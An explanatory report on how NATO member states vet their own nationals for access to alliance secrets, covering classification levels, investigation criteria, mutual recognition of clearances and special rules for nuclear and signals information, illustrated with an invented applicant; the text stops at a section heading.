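# Espionage cases and security vetting inside NATO

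## Who decides who may see NATO secrets?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 European and North American states, founded in 1949. Its members share defence plans, intelligence and technical data. Readers of this material include officials at NATO headquarters in Brussels, officers in the alliance's military commands, civil servants in every member capital and engineers in private firms.

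For the most part, each NATO member state examines its own nationals and decides whether to grant them a clearance, which is a government's formal decision that it trusts a person with classified information up to a stated level. The alliance has no vetting service, and no investigators of its own to look into a candidate's past. Article 3 of its security agreement, which the Dutch government published in its treaty series as *Verdrag tussen de Partijen bij het Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag*, requires member states to clear all "persons of their respective nationality" whose work gives them access to secrets.

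If a Norwegian applies for a post in Brussels, Norway is the home state ("parent nation" in NATO's texts), and Norwegian officials check the applicant. NATO learns the outcome from a short form. The template in NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) has lines for the person's name, birth and nationality, the government that granted the clearance, the level, the expiry date and any remarks. It doesn't require an account of what the investigators found.

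### The four levels

American staff learn NATO's classification levels from the US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing*, which defines each level by the harm a leak would do. The table lists those definitions and the American record-keeping rules alongside the clearance requirement in the 2020 directive.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Clearance needed? | Records (US practice) |
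|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to NATO | Yes | Receipts and logs, plus a disclosure record from each reader for each item |
| NATO SECRET | Serious damage to NATO | Yes | Receipts and logs |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage to NATO's interests | Yes | None, unless the originator wants them |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Disadvantage to NATO's interests | No | None, unless the originator wants them |

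The word "COSMIC" on a top-secret paper shows that the paper belongs to NATO. In the early 1950s, NATO also had COSMIC Secret, COSMIC Confidential and COSMIC Restricted papers. In 1955 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest authority, where all member governments sit, agreed to replace "COSMIC" with "NATO" at these three lower levels, according to *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, NATO's survey of its archives.

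Unlike the higher levels, NATO RESTRICTED does not require a government background check. Readers need only a security briefing and a work reason to see the paper. Norway pressed NATO to abolish the level in 1955, arguing that the definition and handling rules were so vague that they might cause confusion. Denmark also pressed for this later in the decade. Other delegations objected both times, and the level still exists.

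Vetting also has a gap at the top of government. Under the 2020 directive, national law determines how heads of government, ministers, members of parliament and judges get access to NATO secrets, and a state may let them read these secrets without a clearance. They still need a briefing and a work-related reason. The people with the broadest view of alliance policy may therefore never have been vetted.

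### What a clearance does not open

A clearance makes a person eligible to read secrets up to a certain level, but the need-to-know rule limits them to what their job requires. The rule applies at every rank, so even a general with the highest clearance has no right to see a file unrelated to their duties.

Managers first decide which posts need a clearance and at which level. After that, whoever holds a classified document decides who else may see it. The US Department of Defense tells its staff to confirm that a colleague is authorised before sharing classified information, whether in speech or on paper. NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1980), the alliance's security policy at the time, likewise made each holder of classified information responsible for checking the people who received it.

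Originator control limits those officials in turn. Whoever produced a piece of information sets the conditions for its use and release, and the other members have promised in the security agreement not to disclose it outside NATO without the originator's consent. The rule still applies when the information is reused, so if a US government document draws on a NATO secret, the United States may not declassify the NATO portion unless NATO agrees. Similarly, when one member state sends another a national document without a NATO marking, the recipient may not enter it into the NATO system without the sender's written consent.

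An originator can restrict access tightly, as the rules for nuclear information show. American and British atomic secrets released to NATO carry the extra label ATOMAL. To see them, US staff need the clearances that the United States uses for its domestic nuclear secrets, and interim clearances are not accepted.

### Who employs the reader

Three groups of people work at NATO headquarters. Employees have a contract with NATO itself. Seconded staff are on loan from a member government and usually go back to it. Members of a national delegation work for their own government and represent it in the alliance's committees. Under NATO's 2020 directive, when anyone in these groups takes up a post that needs a clearance, their home state must confirm that they have one.

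The three groups differ in who supervises them after they are cleared. The directive makes the employing organisation responsible for granting access to classified papers and for much of the supervision after clearance, known as aftercare. For employed and seconded staff, that organisation is a NATO body, which must report security concerns to the home state. Delegates are employed by their home state, so one government hires, clears and supervises them, and NATO only receives the form. In all three groups, the home state alone decides whether someone keeps their clearance when damaging information about them emerges.

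NATO officials can make limited exceptions themselves. In a crisis, the head of a NATO body may grant access in writing to someone without the right clearance, provided that the need is absolute and there are no reasonable doubts about the person's loyalty. An officer of one-star rank or the civilian equivalent may let a cleared person read specific items one level above their clearance, on a one-time basis. An interpreter who is indispensable because of their mother tongue may work with selected COSMIC TOP SECRET material without the appropriate clearance if a senior official accepts a compelling written case. When a home state is slow to renew an expired clearance, the employing body may accept the risk and keep the person at work, reviewing the decision every six months. None of these powers includes a means of investigation, so officials rely on the person's record at work and what the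 home state has told them.

One of the three institutions that run the system is the National Security Authority, the office in each member state that is responsible for NATO secrets and clearances in that country. Each government chooses where to place it. In the United States the Secretary of Defense holds the role, while Britain's authority is in the Cabinet Office. British guidance, *United Kingdom Security Vetting international personnel security clearances*, directs outside bodies that want a UK national vetted to the British government's online system, where they need a sponsor's account before they can apply.

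All member states sit on the Security Committee, which advises the Council on security policy and approved the 2020 directive. The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's civil service (the International Staff), coordinates security, inspects how members and NATO bodies protect alliance information, and advises on the rules.

### How the rule took shape

The first security agreement dates from January 1950, when the Council approved a text for signature "at a military level". The founding members' chiefs of staff signed it, except in Iceland, which had none. They agreed to respect one another's classification markings, not to use the information for non-military production, and not to pass it to other nations without the originator's consent. NATO's archival survey also records a clause to protect patent rights, but its summary of the agreement contains nothing about clearing people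 for access.

The question of who decides who may see NATO secrets became harder to avoid in April 1952, when the alliance introduced revised security regulations and moved its headquarters from London to Paris. The French Communist Party then had around 600,000 members and more than five million voters, according to *The Cold War*, a page of NATO's own history, while Britain had very few communists. NATO responded by strengthening physical security. It ordered a five-storey safe with a lift inside, so that documents could move between floors without crossing the building, and it had a direct line to the local police station. But it left France to vet French employees, just as the other members vetted their own citizens. The allies did not insist on checking the host country's nationals themselves, even though the move to Paris gave them a strong reason to do so.

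Also in 1952, the Council agreed to set up the Security Committee and, under it, a Security Bureau, the forerunner of today's NATO Office of Security. An assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police became the Bureau's first head in April 1953. How much power this small office should have over governments was a sensitive question, and Canada, for one, feared that it might come to influence national security policies.

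In March 1955 the Council adopted a new security policy with common principles and minimum standards. It recorded that one paragraph on the Bureau's duties did not give the Bureau any "executive or other authority within national systems". This is probably the clearest statement from the early years of the limits of NATO's authority. NATO could set standards and inspect how members met them, but it could not give orders to a member's security service.

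The 1955 policy lasted, with many amendments, into the twenty-first century. By 1980 it required a clearance for access to anything marked CONFIDENTIAL or above. To qualify, a person had to be of "unquestioned loyalty" and have a character and habits that cast no doubt on their trustworthiness. The home state could also block some private travel. A member of NATO's staff who wanted to visit a country on the list of special security risks had to ask the head of the command or agency, who had to consult the traveller's National Security Authority. The head could refuse the trip but could not allow it against that authority's advice.

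The current *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1997) replaced the promises of the chiefs of staff with a treaty between states. Governments concluded it in Brussels on 6 March 1997, and it came into force on 16 August 1998 after the first ratifications. Article 2 obliges each member to have a National Security Authority and to apply standards that give classified information "a common degree of protection". Article 3 requires members to clear their nationals. NATO replaced its 1955 policy in 2002 and revised the new one in 2020, along with the directive on personnel. The revised directive is binding and makes National Security Authorities or other competent national bodies responsible for investigations "on their nationals", which is more formal than the rule of seventy years earlier but the same in substance.

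### Why states kept vetting for themselves

The archival survey of the Security Committee's work up to 1958 covers disputes about classification levels, the contents of a training film and whether the French embassy in Moscow could keep a registry of NATO's top-secret papers. It mentions no proposal for a common vetting service. The governments seem to have taken national vetting for granted, so their reasons have to be inferred from the arrangements they made.

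The most obvious reason is that an investigation depends on searching police and security-service records, which no government lets outsiders read because they can reveal informants, methods and the limits of what a service knows. The 2020 directive works around this problem. When a clearance comes up for renewal and the person has been living in another member state, the home state asks that state to search its own records and report back without sharing the files.

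Between October and December 1952, officials from the three leading allies of the early Cold War, the United States, Britain and France, toured one another's ministries, aircraft factories and security agencies to compare methods. Their report (Tripartite Security Working Group, 1952) recommended that each government organise its records on espionage and subversion so that its own departments could use them when hiring. It also proposed regular meetings and common standards, but not a shared index of names.

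The same report brings out a second obstacle, which was domestic law. The three governments differed on what they could do to a doubtful official:

- The United States ran a loyalty programme for all civilian federal employees and applicants. It had recently lowered the bar for dismissal from reasonable grounds to believe a person disloyal to a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty.
- Britain checked everyone with access above RESTRICTED against the records of its Security Service. For the most vital posts it had just added "positive vetting", in which candidates filled in a questionnaire and named two referees. London had resisted American pressure for such a procedure for years.
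- France had no law under which it could dismiss a civil servant or an officer for political opinions. Its head of government had instructed ministers to use whatever rules existed, and otherwise to move suspect staff away from posts of confidence. The armed forces' security service gave an opinion, and the minister concerned decided.

A single NATO office would have had to choose among these approaches and defend its choice to parliaments and courts that had never agreed to it. Setting common minimum standards was much easier. The Tripartite Security Working Group asked for people of "unquestionable loyalty" whose habits and associates would "cast no doubt upon their trustworthiness", and left each government to find them by its own methods. NATO's later policy uses almost the same words, which suggests that the alliance's standard came from the group's wording or from an earlier text that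 both drew on.

Distrust between members also stood in the way of a common vetting service. In October 1952 experts from twelve member states met in Paris to discuss cooperation against communist subversion. They agreed to exchange general information about hostile methods across the whole alliance, but thought that pairs or regional groups of countries would normally handle concrete cases better. This preference persisted. After the alliance appointed its first Assistant Secretary General for Intelligence and Security in October 2016, the NATO Defense College listed political distrust among the reasons national services had not shared intelligence with all the allies at once. A common vetting service would have required them to share it about named individuals, including their own citizens.

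## How does a government clear someone for NATO work?

An invented case shows how a home state applies NATO's minimum standards. Maja is a 31-year-old engineer who designs radar software. She is a citizen of a NATO member state and, through her father, of Brazil. She spent two of the last five years working in Japan, and she is still paying off the debts of a failed company. A NATO agency offers her a job.

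The agency's managers have decided that Maja's post needs a NATO SECRET clearance, so the agency sends her home state a form with her name, her date and place of birth, the clearance level and the reason for the request. If she already held a suitable clearance, her government would only have to confirm it. She has never held one, so the National Security Authority, or another office the government has chosen, opens an investigation. It must do so with her knowledge and consent, as far as national law allows.

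### What the investigators look at

NATO's 2020 personnel directive requires three steps to clear someone for NATO CONFIDENTIAL or NATO SECRET. First, the candidate fills in a questionnaire. Officials then verify the candidate's identity, date and place of birth, and past and present nationalities, and consider whether time abroad or old contacts could expose the candidate to foreign pressure. Finally, they search security, criminal and police records. These enquiries must cover at least the last five years, or the time since the candidate turned 18 if that is shorter.

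At this level, the directive does not require an interview with Maja, a check of her finances or a call to a former employer, although it states that such enquiries may be relevant where national law permits them. A candidate with clean records and a plausible questionnaire can therefore satisfy the minimum requirements without meeting anyone.

Clearance for COSMIC TOP SECRET requires wider enquiries, which go back ten years and extend to the candidate's finances, education, employment and any military service, including the type of discharge. Investigators look for unexplained wealth and serious debt. They interview the candidate, especially if the first enquiries turned up something damaging, and people who can give an unbiased view of the candidate's loyalty and reliability. In countries where candidates name referees, investigators must speak to them unless there is a good reason not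 to.

A state that holds these interviews can look back seven years instead of ten. Setting a longer period for cases without interviews is slightly odd, because the directive makes them mandatory. It may be a compromise between governments that prefer interviews and those that rely on files.

The police in Maja's home state are unlikely to know what she did during her two years in Japan. The directive requires investigators to fill such gaps by other means, and suggests asking the countries where the candidate has lived or worked. Japan is not a NATO member, so the directive cannot oblige it to answer.

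### The decision

Officials assess what they have found against fourteen criteria, which fall into four groups:

- Four criteria concern hostile activity: spying, terrorism, sabotage or treason; association with people who do such things or with foreign services that threaten NATO; membership of an organisation that seeks to overthrow a member's government unlawfully; and support for such an organisation.
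- Four concern honesty and conduct: lying or holding back important information, particularly during vetting; criminal offences; dishonest, disloyal, unreliable or indiscreet behaviour; and serious or repeated breaches of security rules, including misuse of computer systems.
- Three concern pressure: conduct, including sexual behaviour, that could invite blackmail; exposure to foreign services or terrorist groups, whether directly or through relatives; and serious money troubles or unexplained wealth.
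- Three concern health: alcohol abuse, drug use, and any illness or mental or emotional condition that may make the person a security risk.

The criteria identify the facts that matter but do not set how much each one counts, and none is an automatic bar. Two member states could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same file and both comply with the directive. Maja's debts need not stop her. The directive allows a state to overlook signs of vulnerability, such as debt or a spouse or close relative whom someone could threaten, if her loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability are otherwise beyond dispute. Her Brazilian citizenship calls for special attention but is no reason in itself to refuse her, provided that her home state sees no actual or potential conflict of loyalty.

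British practice also depends on judgement. *Government security vetting*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains that there are no set criteria for passing or failing. The assessor weighs the favourable and unfavourable information against the demands of the role, and considers how open the candidate has been about anything worrying. If Maja were applying in Britain, she would do well to mention the failed company before anyone asked. If the decision went against her, she could request an internal review and then appeal to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an official body.

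Germany can weigh foreign exposure heavily. A court decision of January 2026, reproduced by the legal database Omnilex (2026), concerns a career soldier whose superior had described him as very reliable and a model for others. The security officer nevertheless found in September 2023 that he was a security risk, citing a particular intelligence threat from a "state with special security risk", the German term for countries such as Russia. The soldier, who would have to wait five years for another check, contested the finding in court. Under the directive, another member state might have decided that his good record outweighed the foreign threat.

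If Maja's government approves her, the agency briefs her on her duties and she acknowledges them in writing. If she takes up the post more than 12 months after her government issued the clearance, the agency must ask whether the clearance is still valid. The same applies after a 12-month break from working for NATO or a member government.

### Renewal and aftercare

A clearance lasts at most ten years at NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET, and at most seven at COSMIC TOP SECRET, though governments may set shorter periods. Under the British Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice Number 2014/03* (2014), NATO clearances lasted five years for employees of firms without a Facility Security Clearance, the government's approval for a company to hold classified material.

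To renew her clearance, Maja fills in a new questionnaire. The agency compares her answers with its own personnel and security files, then sends her home state the results and an account of her security record. For a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance, her government may also interview her. If it decides it needs a more detailed investigation, it should speak to at least two people who know her.

The directive urges governments to consider that deeper investigation when an official has stayed abroad through more than one renewal. By then, an official with a top-level clearance may have spent 14 years in Brussels, and her government may have few recent records of her. It would depend largely on information from her employer and the Belgian authorities.

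The agency is responsible for aftercare between renewals. The directive recommends managers who notice and deal with worrying behaviour, appraisals that cover security, regular training, and controls that reveal attempts to enter rooms or computer systems without permission. It also recommends that clearance holders report changes in their personal circumstances, above all at COSMIC TOP SECRET. These measures are optional ("should"), but the employer must ("shall") report security concerns to the home state. An agency can therefore meet the binding rule by reporting whatever it happens to notice, even if it has made little effort to look.

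Member states fill this gap differently. Britain relies partly on its clearance holders, who must report a change of name or nationality and any new partner, according to the government guidance *United Kingdom Security Vetting existing clearance holders*. Germany introduced a broader duty in January 2026 through the *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Sicherheitsüberprüfungsgesetzes und zur Änderung beamtenrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. Holders must immediately report in writing any contact with foreign intelligence services, links to criminal, terrorist or extremist groups, insolvency or debt enforcement, and criminal proceedings. They must also report such events in their partner's life. Both systems are weak because people with something to hide have the most reason not to report it.

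The United States has gone furthest in checking clearance holders without their help. Under "continuous vetting", computers search official records and alert security staff when something new appears. At the end of June 2026, the agency that conducts most federal background investigations stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across the US government. Staff still update their questionnaires every five years, which probably helps the United States meet NATO's requirement for a new questionnaire at renewal.

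Someone has to find out what each alert means. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) records that pending investigations arising from alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. An automatic search also finds only what reaches a database, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy, so it would miss a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer in a café.

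### Access without the usual clearance

Maja's investigation could take months, and the agency may want her sooner. Once the process has begun, her home state can issue an interim clearance if its law allows this and it sees no apparent risk. Someone who already holds a lower clearance can provisionally take up a post that requires a higher one while the investigation continues. The NATO body must first check that the person has no serious or repeated security breaches on record. In both cases the body must inform the home state, and it periodically sends the NATO Office of Security a list of the people concerned.

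In the United States, about 80% of workers going through vetting can start before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. They begin based on their forms, fingerprints and a few searches that tend to be informative. This figure covers federal vetting in general, including jobs with no access to secrets, and only about half of the agencies supplied data, so it does not show how many Americans read NATO documents on an interim clearance. German law, as written, is stricter. Apart from listed exceptions, nobody may begin sensitive work until a completed check has found no security risk.

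NATO officials can make exceptions for people already at work, but only under certain conditions. Before someone reads material one level above their clearance, their supervisor must justify the need in writing. If the need recurs or lasts longer than six months, the person must obtain the higher clearance. An employing body can keep someone at work on an expired clearance only if the home state confirms that the renewal is under way. This exception is reviewed every six months, but the directive does not limit the number of reviews, so a slow government could in principle leave someone reading NATO secrets on an expired clearance for years.

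The exceptions for interpreters and emergencies can give access to people whom no government has vetted. Interpreters may come from outside the alliance, but the only classified computer system they may use is one set up solely for their task. In an emergency, officials should, where possible, give access to COSMIC TOP SECRET papers only to people already cleared for NATO SECRET or for their own country's top-secret material.

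National law governs politicians' access, and Britain has long held that elected politicians should not undergo vetting. New ministers instead disclose relevant information to an ethics team in the Cabinet Office, according to the Institute for Government. Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament do undergo vetting, so a backbencher on it may have faced more checks than the defence secretary.

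Citizens of non-NATO countries can also gain access if they serve as full members of a NATO state's armed forces or government. They must need the information for a specified NATO operation, mission, activity or programme, and the state that employs them has to satisfy four conditions:

- It would be willing to share its own secrets of a similar kind and level with the person's country of citizenship.
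- It has vetted the person at least as rigorously as NATO requires for a citizen of a member state.
- It has enough legal control over the person to punish mishandling.
- It gives the person no ATOMAL information or other specially restricted material.

The directive treats Canada's permanent residents as NATO nationals, so these conditions do not apply to them. In the defence industry, a member state may also clear a citizen of another member state, an exception to the rule that the home state decides.

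### Britain, Germany and the United States

Maja's experience would depend a good deal on her nationality. In Britain, a post with regular access to secret material normally requires a Security Check. The official guide *National security vetting* (2024) lists a questionnaire, employer's files, criminal records including spent convictions, Security Service (MI5) records, and a credit history as parts of the check. The credit check goes beyond NATO's minimum for this level. Interviews are exceptional, so Maja would probably not have one.

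Regular access to top-secret material requires Developed Vetting. An investigator interviews the candidate in detail and speaks to referees. The financial review covers assets, debts, income and spending, and takes a partner's finances into account. Britain reviews Security Checks after ten years in most cases and Developed Vetting after seven, the same limits NATO sets.

Germany has three levels of security check. *Hinweise zur Sicherheitsüberprüfung* describes Berlin's state version, in which the second level extends the basic checks to the candidate's spouse or partner and the third adds interviews with referees. Under the 2026 federal law, the third level applies to people with access to top-secret papers or to a large number of secret ones. Investigators must speak to at least one of the referees the candidate names. The law also provides for enquiries to the archive of the Stasi, East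 Germany's secret police.

The same law extended internet searches, including social media, to every level, and candidates must now give their usernames. Cordula Hallmann, a director at Germany's domestic intelligence service, told parliament in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2025) that these searches were an effective way to spot extremism and links to hostile states. Her service carries out about 60,000 checks a year for German authorities and companies and another 10,000 for international partners. In the same statement, she said she expected the work of searching to grow at least tenfold and asked for more staff.

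If Maja were German, she would have the right to respond to the facts against her before officials declared her a security risk. The intelligence service would advise, but the authority responsible for her post would decide. It could reject the advice if it gave reasons, and the service would record the disagreement. Her years in Japan might hurt her chances more than they would under NATO's rules alone, because the authority must end the procedure if it cannot check a candidate's history for the required period.

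The clearest difference between the three countries is the polygraph, a machine that records bodily signs of stress during questioning. Some American posts require one. It is not among the British checks, the German reform did not add it, and NATO's directive does not mention it. The trade publication ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons some candidates wait six months to a year or longer.

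Waiting times are harder to compare because each country counts different cases. The German figure below comes from *Verteidigungsfähigkeit braucht praxistauglichen Geheimschutz* (2026), a paper by Bitkom, a digital industry association that wants faster vetting. Hallmann reported that her service had already shortened its procedures considerably.

| Country and check | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
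| Britain, NATO clearance for some contractors, 2014 | About 4 weeks | Ministry of Defence |
| Britain, Developed Vetting | Can exceed 6 months | Institute for Government |
| Germany, all levels | Often several months | Bitkom |
| US government, moderate-risk posts (includes Secret), early 2026 | 85 days; target 40 | Performance Accountability Council |
| US government, high-risk posts (includes Top Secret), early 2026 | 148 days; target 75 | Performance Accountability Council |
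| US defence industry, Secret | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
| US defence industry, Top Secret | 243 days | ClearanceJobs |

For American industry applicants, the longest stage is the decision that follows the investigation. Of the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, the investigation takes 97 and the decision 126. The government-wide figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. When the council began to count every case in mid-2026, the average investigation for a high-risk post rose from 67 days to 82. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had earlier found errors and omissions in the statistics officials use to oversee the process, so even the American numbers are approximate.

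Bitkom's members also complain that German authorities do not always recognise one another's checks, so an employee who has passed one may have to go through another for a different office. The law allows an authority to rely on an equal or higher check from the past five years but does not require it to. A German ministry may therefore repeat vetting that another German office has already done, while NATO expects it to accept a clearance from any of 31 other governments.

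## Why do allies accept one another's clearances?

Suppose Maja's government grants her a clearance. Its National Security Authority keeps the file, including any doubts about her debts. The NATO agency that wants to hire her gets only a short form called a Personnel Security Clearance Confirmation.

### The confirmation form

NATO's template starts with Maja's surname, her forenames as they appear on her passport or identity card, and her date and place of birth. These details let a security officer check that the person at the door is the person her government cleared.

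The next line is for nationality, with no instruction about second citizenships. Maja's home state could enter only its own nationality, and the agency would not learn from the form that she is also Brazilian.

In the form's central sentence, a named government states that it has cleared Maja "in accordance with current NATO regulations" and that she is suitable to be entrusted with information up to a specified level. By completing it, the government vouches for its own procedure as well as for Maja, but the agency cannot check either from the form.

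Maja's level is NATO SECRET. A confirmation covers some subjects, including nuclear weapons, only if it has an extra label beside the level. Her government could mention the failed company in the line for remarks that follows, but the directive does not call for this.

The form also has an expiry date, but no separate line for the date of the original clearance, so the agency can see when Maja's confirmation runs out but not how old the checks are. States choose how long a clearance lasts, so two NATO SECRET clearances that both expire in 2030 could rest on investigations from 2020 and 2025.

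The bottom of the form gives the name, telephone number and email address of the confirming authority. Some states also add a signature or stamp. NATO keeps a list of the competent offices and their contact details, so a recipient with doubts can at least find out whether the form is genuine.

An older American form, the Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office's *Certificate of Security Clearance*, had more lines, including ones for the holder's employer, the holder's passport or identity card number, the purpose and length of the visit, and the person who had briefed the holder on NATO's rules. These details would have helped a guard or a host, but the form had no line for the investigators' findings either.

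### What the recipient can ask

A few months into Maja's job, her agency sends her to a classified meeting at a military command in another country. The command needs confirmation of her clearance, which should arrive through official channels. She may carry it herself only in exceptional circumstances. Her agency can send the confirmation. The command then relies on the agency, which relies on Maja's government. In urgent cases, her National Security Authority can contact the command's security office directly.

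The command can find out whether the clearance exists, what level it is and how long it lasts, but the directive offers no procedure for obtaining the file or repeating the investigation. This arrangement is old. Under NATO's 1980 policy, governments certified in advance that the delegates they sent to a conference had the right clearance.

If Maja's government later suspends or withdraws her clearance, it must tell everyone to whom it has confirmed the clearance, and the agency must stop her access to classified information. Suppose Maja instead leaves the agency for a defence firm in Italy, and the Italian authorities learn that she has been meeting a Russian intelligence officer. NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) requires them to inform her home state immediately, so that it can decide whether she keeps her clearance. The directive sets no deadline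 for that decision.

The same directive sets the conditions for the defence-industry exception to the home state's monopoly. Normally, Italy would obtain a clearance or an assurance from Maja's government before letting her work on a classified NATO contract. If Italian law permits, it may instead clear her itself, provided that:

- she has lived in Italy for at least five consecutive years;
- Italian records contain nothing against her;
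- the contract does not involve COSMIC TOP SECRET material;
- Italy has asked her home state for an assurance that it knows of no reason to refuse her.

The last condition is oddly worded, since it requires the host state to request the assurance but does not specify what happens if no answer comes. The five-year rule makes more sense, because by then the host state has useful records of its own and the home state's are going out of date.

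Governments also accept parts of one another's investigations. When an American applying for a NATO job has lived in another member state, the US Department of Defense can accept that state's enquiries into the applicant's time there as meeting the American standard.

### What a NATO clearance does not open

NATO members recognise one another's clearances for NATO's own classified information and, under the 1997 security agreement, for national secrets that one member gives another for a NATO programme, project or contract. For that material, a Norwegian clearance counts in Brussels, Ankara or Ottawa.

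Two members that want to build a submarine together outside NATO need their own legal basis, usually a bilateral security agreement. In it, each state promises to protect the other's secrets, matches its classification levels to the other's and accepts the other's clearances on stated terms. The agreement binds only the two states that signed it, so a third ally cannot invoke it, even if all three sit on the same NATO committees.

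A clearance shows that a government trusts the person who holds it, but it does not oblige other allies to share their national secrets. The United States, for example, marks some documents NOFORN, meaning that no foreign national may see them. A British general with a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance has no right to see these documents, even if they would be useful for the general's NATO job.

The limits also apply within NATO's own projects. Under the 2015 directive, the states taking part in a programme decide which outsiders, including other NATO members, may receive its information. An engineer from a member state that stayed out of a missile programme may be refused its information despite holding the required clearance.

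### Nuclear information

Nuclear information, marked ATOMAL, has the most elaborate extra rules. They come from an agreement the allies concluded in Paris in June 1964, which took effect in March 1965. The United States largely controls what the agreement covers, because the treaty text on the Dutch government's website (Overheid.nl, 1965) defines American "atomic information" as whatever the United States designates as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, its two legal categories for nuclear secrets.

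Joining NATO does not by itself give a state access to American nuclear information. Croatia joined in April 2009, but President Obama did not send Congress the message printed in *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Cooperation* (U.S. Congress, 2013) until September 2013. Croatia had already signed the nuclear agreement, but American law also required the president to determine that sharing would not create an unreasonable risk, and Congress to have the text for 60 days of continuous session. Until both requirements were met, a Croatian clearance at any level did not give access to American nuclear documents.

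Once a state has joined, the security annex in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag, tot samenwerking* (2020), published in the Dutch treaty series, sets further limits on its people. When the United States gives atomic information to NATO, cleared nationals of member states may see it if their work requires it. When it gives the information to a single member state, only that state's nationals may see it. An Italian employed in the Dutch defence ministry could therefore not read an ATOMAL paper that Washington had sent to The Hague, even with a valid Italian clearance.

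Article VI of the agreement, which also appears in Likumi.lv's *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*, lets Washington restrict access further by specifying which categories of people may see the information it provides.

The annex also bars anyone from copying a secret or top-secret document without American approval, except in an emergency. By 31 March each year, every member state and NATO body that receives the material must report what arrived in the previous year and who got it. It must also certify that it has physically counted all the atomic documents it is responsible for, and list any that are missing.

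The United States can also review its allies' security systems. NATO inspectors must visit every recipient at least once a year, and Washington receives copies of their reports. The recipient has 30 days to report how it has corrected any faults, and the Secretary General takes unresolved cases to the Council. American working groups may also visit allied agencies to examine their procedures.

The annex still leaves each person's clearance to their own government. The United States was sharing details of the numbers, locations and yields of nuclear weapons, and it had enough leverage to demand yearly inspections and document counts, but it did not obtain a right to vet the Dutch or Italian officers who would read the documents. This is probably the best evidence of how firmly states hold on to vetting their own nationals.

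The agreement is narrower still on America's own nuclear war plans. A technical annex lists what Washington may share, including the expected results of the "strategic air offensive", but only as far as they influence NATO's planning. The plan for the offensive is not listed, although a final clause lets American officials add other information they consider necessary to support NATO. Military reactors and the nuclear engines of ships and submarines are excluded altogether.

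### Signals intelligence

Signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals, has a separate label, BOHEMIA, and material used to encrypt messages is marked CRYPTO. A COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance alone is not enough to work with either, so a NATO body must add the relevant label when it asks the person's home state to confirm their clearance.

Governments guard signals intelligence closely because a single report can reveal which code they have broken or which telephone they are listening to, and the target can then change it. They share much of it in groups smaller than NATO. The best known is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Three of its members belong to NATO, but a NATO clearance does not admit the other 29 allies to the group.

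### Is recognition a good bargain?

The most obvious benefit of accepting one another's clearances is speed. A single investigation can take months, and if every ally insisted on its own, an official cleared by one member would need 31 more investigations before attending a meeting of all 32. Even separate agreements between pairs of states would be cumbersome, since connecting every member would require 496 of them.

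A second investigation would also add little. A Norwegian's police records, former colleagues and old neighbours are mostly in Norway, so a Portuguese investigator would have to ask the Norwegian authorities for help and would mostly receive information they already had. Each extra copy of the file would give a hostile service another place to steal it from, and the service could use the person's listed debts, foreign relatives and health problems to recruit them.

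Accepting one another's clearances also helps keep allies equal. NATO governments decide by consensus, and each chooses its own representatives. If the United States could reject a Portuguese delegate after reading the delegate's vetting file, it would gain some control over who speaks for Portugal. Small states would be unlikely to accept this unless they could reject American delegates too, and the United States would probably not allow that.

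The main objection is that shared secrets are only as secure as the weakest member's vetting. A hostile intelligence service that wants a document that circulates in 32 capitals can look for the one where vetting is most careless.

An invented example shows how much one state's weak vetting can matter. Suppose 20 people in each member state read the same document. In 31 states, one reader in 10,000 is a spy, and in the last state, one in 100 is a spy. The chance that at least one spy reads the document is about 23%, compared with 6% if the last state is excluded. That state has 3% of the readers but accounts for most of the risk.

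| Invented case | Chance that a spy reads the document |
|---|---|
| 20 readers in every state | 23% |
| Perfect vetting in the 31 stronger states | 18% |
| Only 2 readers in the weak state | 8% |

This calculation wrongly assumes that spies turn up independently of one another, and the real rates are unknown. Still, it suggests that the careful members gain little by becoming more careful, and more by improving the weak state's vetting or sending it fewer copies. Need-to-know rules eliminate some of those copies without singling anyone out. Deliberately withholding information from one government is much more hostile.

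Defenders of the system point out that every state must carry out the same minimum checks for a clearance, and that NATO inspects how members protect its information. Under the nuclear agreement, members also may not protect atomic information less strictly than the rules required when the agreement took effect in 1965.

Inspection against written rules works well against neglect but less well against poor judgement. If a state skips the criminal-records search or lets clearances lapse, an inspector can compare its practice with the rule. But an official can complete every required check on a candidate with large unexplained payments, accept a feeble explanation and still produce a valid confirmation. Even the American visits under the nuclear agreement are meant to establish only that the allies' security systems are adequate and reasonably comparable, and they do not reopen individual decisions.

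Common standards don't help much if the official who applies them is working for an adversary, because the allies would receive the same form, with the same wording, as they would from an honest official.

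## What can NATO itself do about a suspected spy?

Suppose Maja, now working at a NATO agency in Belgium, starts photographing files that have nothing to do with radar, and a colleague reports her. NATO's staff can check the agency's access logs, stop her from seeing classified papers and tell governments what they have learned. Only her home state and Belgium, as the host state, have the powers to withdraw her clearance, search her flat, arrest her or put her on trial.

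### The NATO Office of Security

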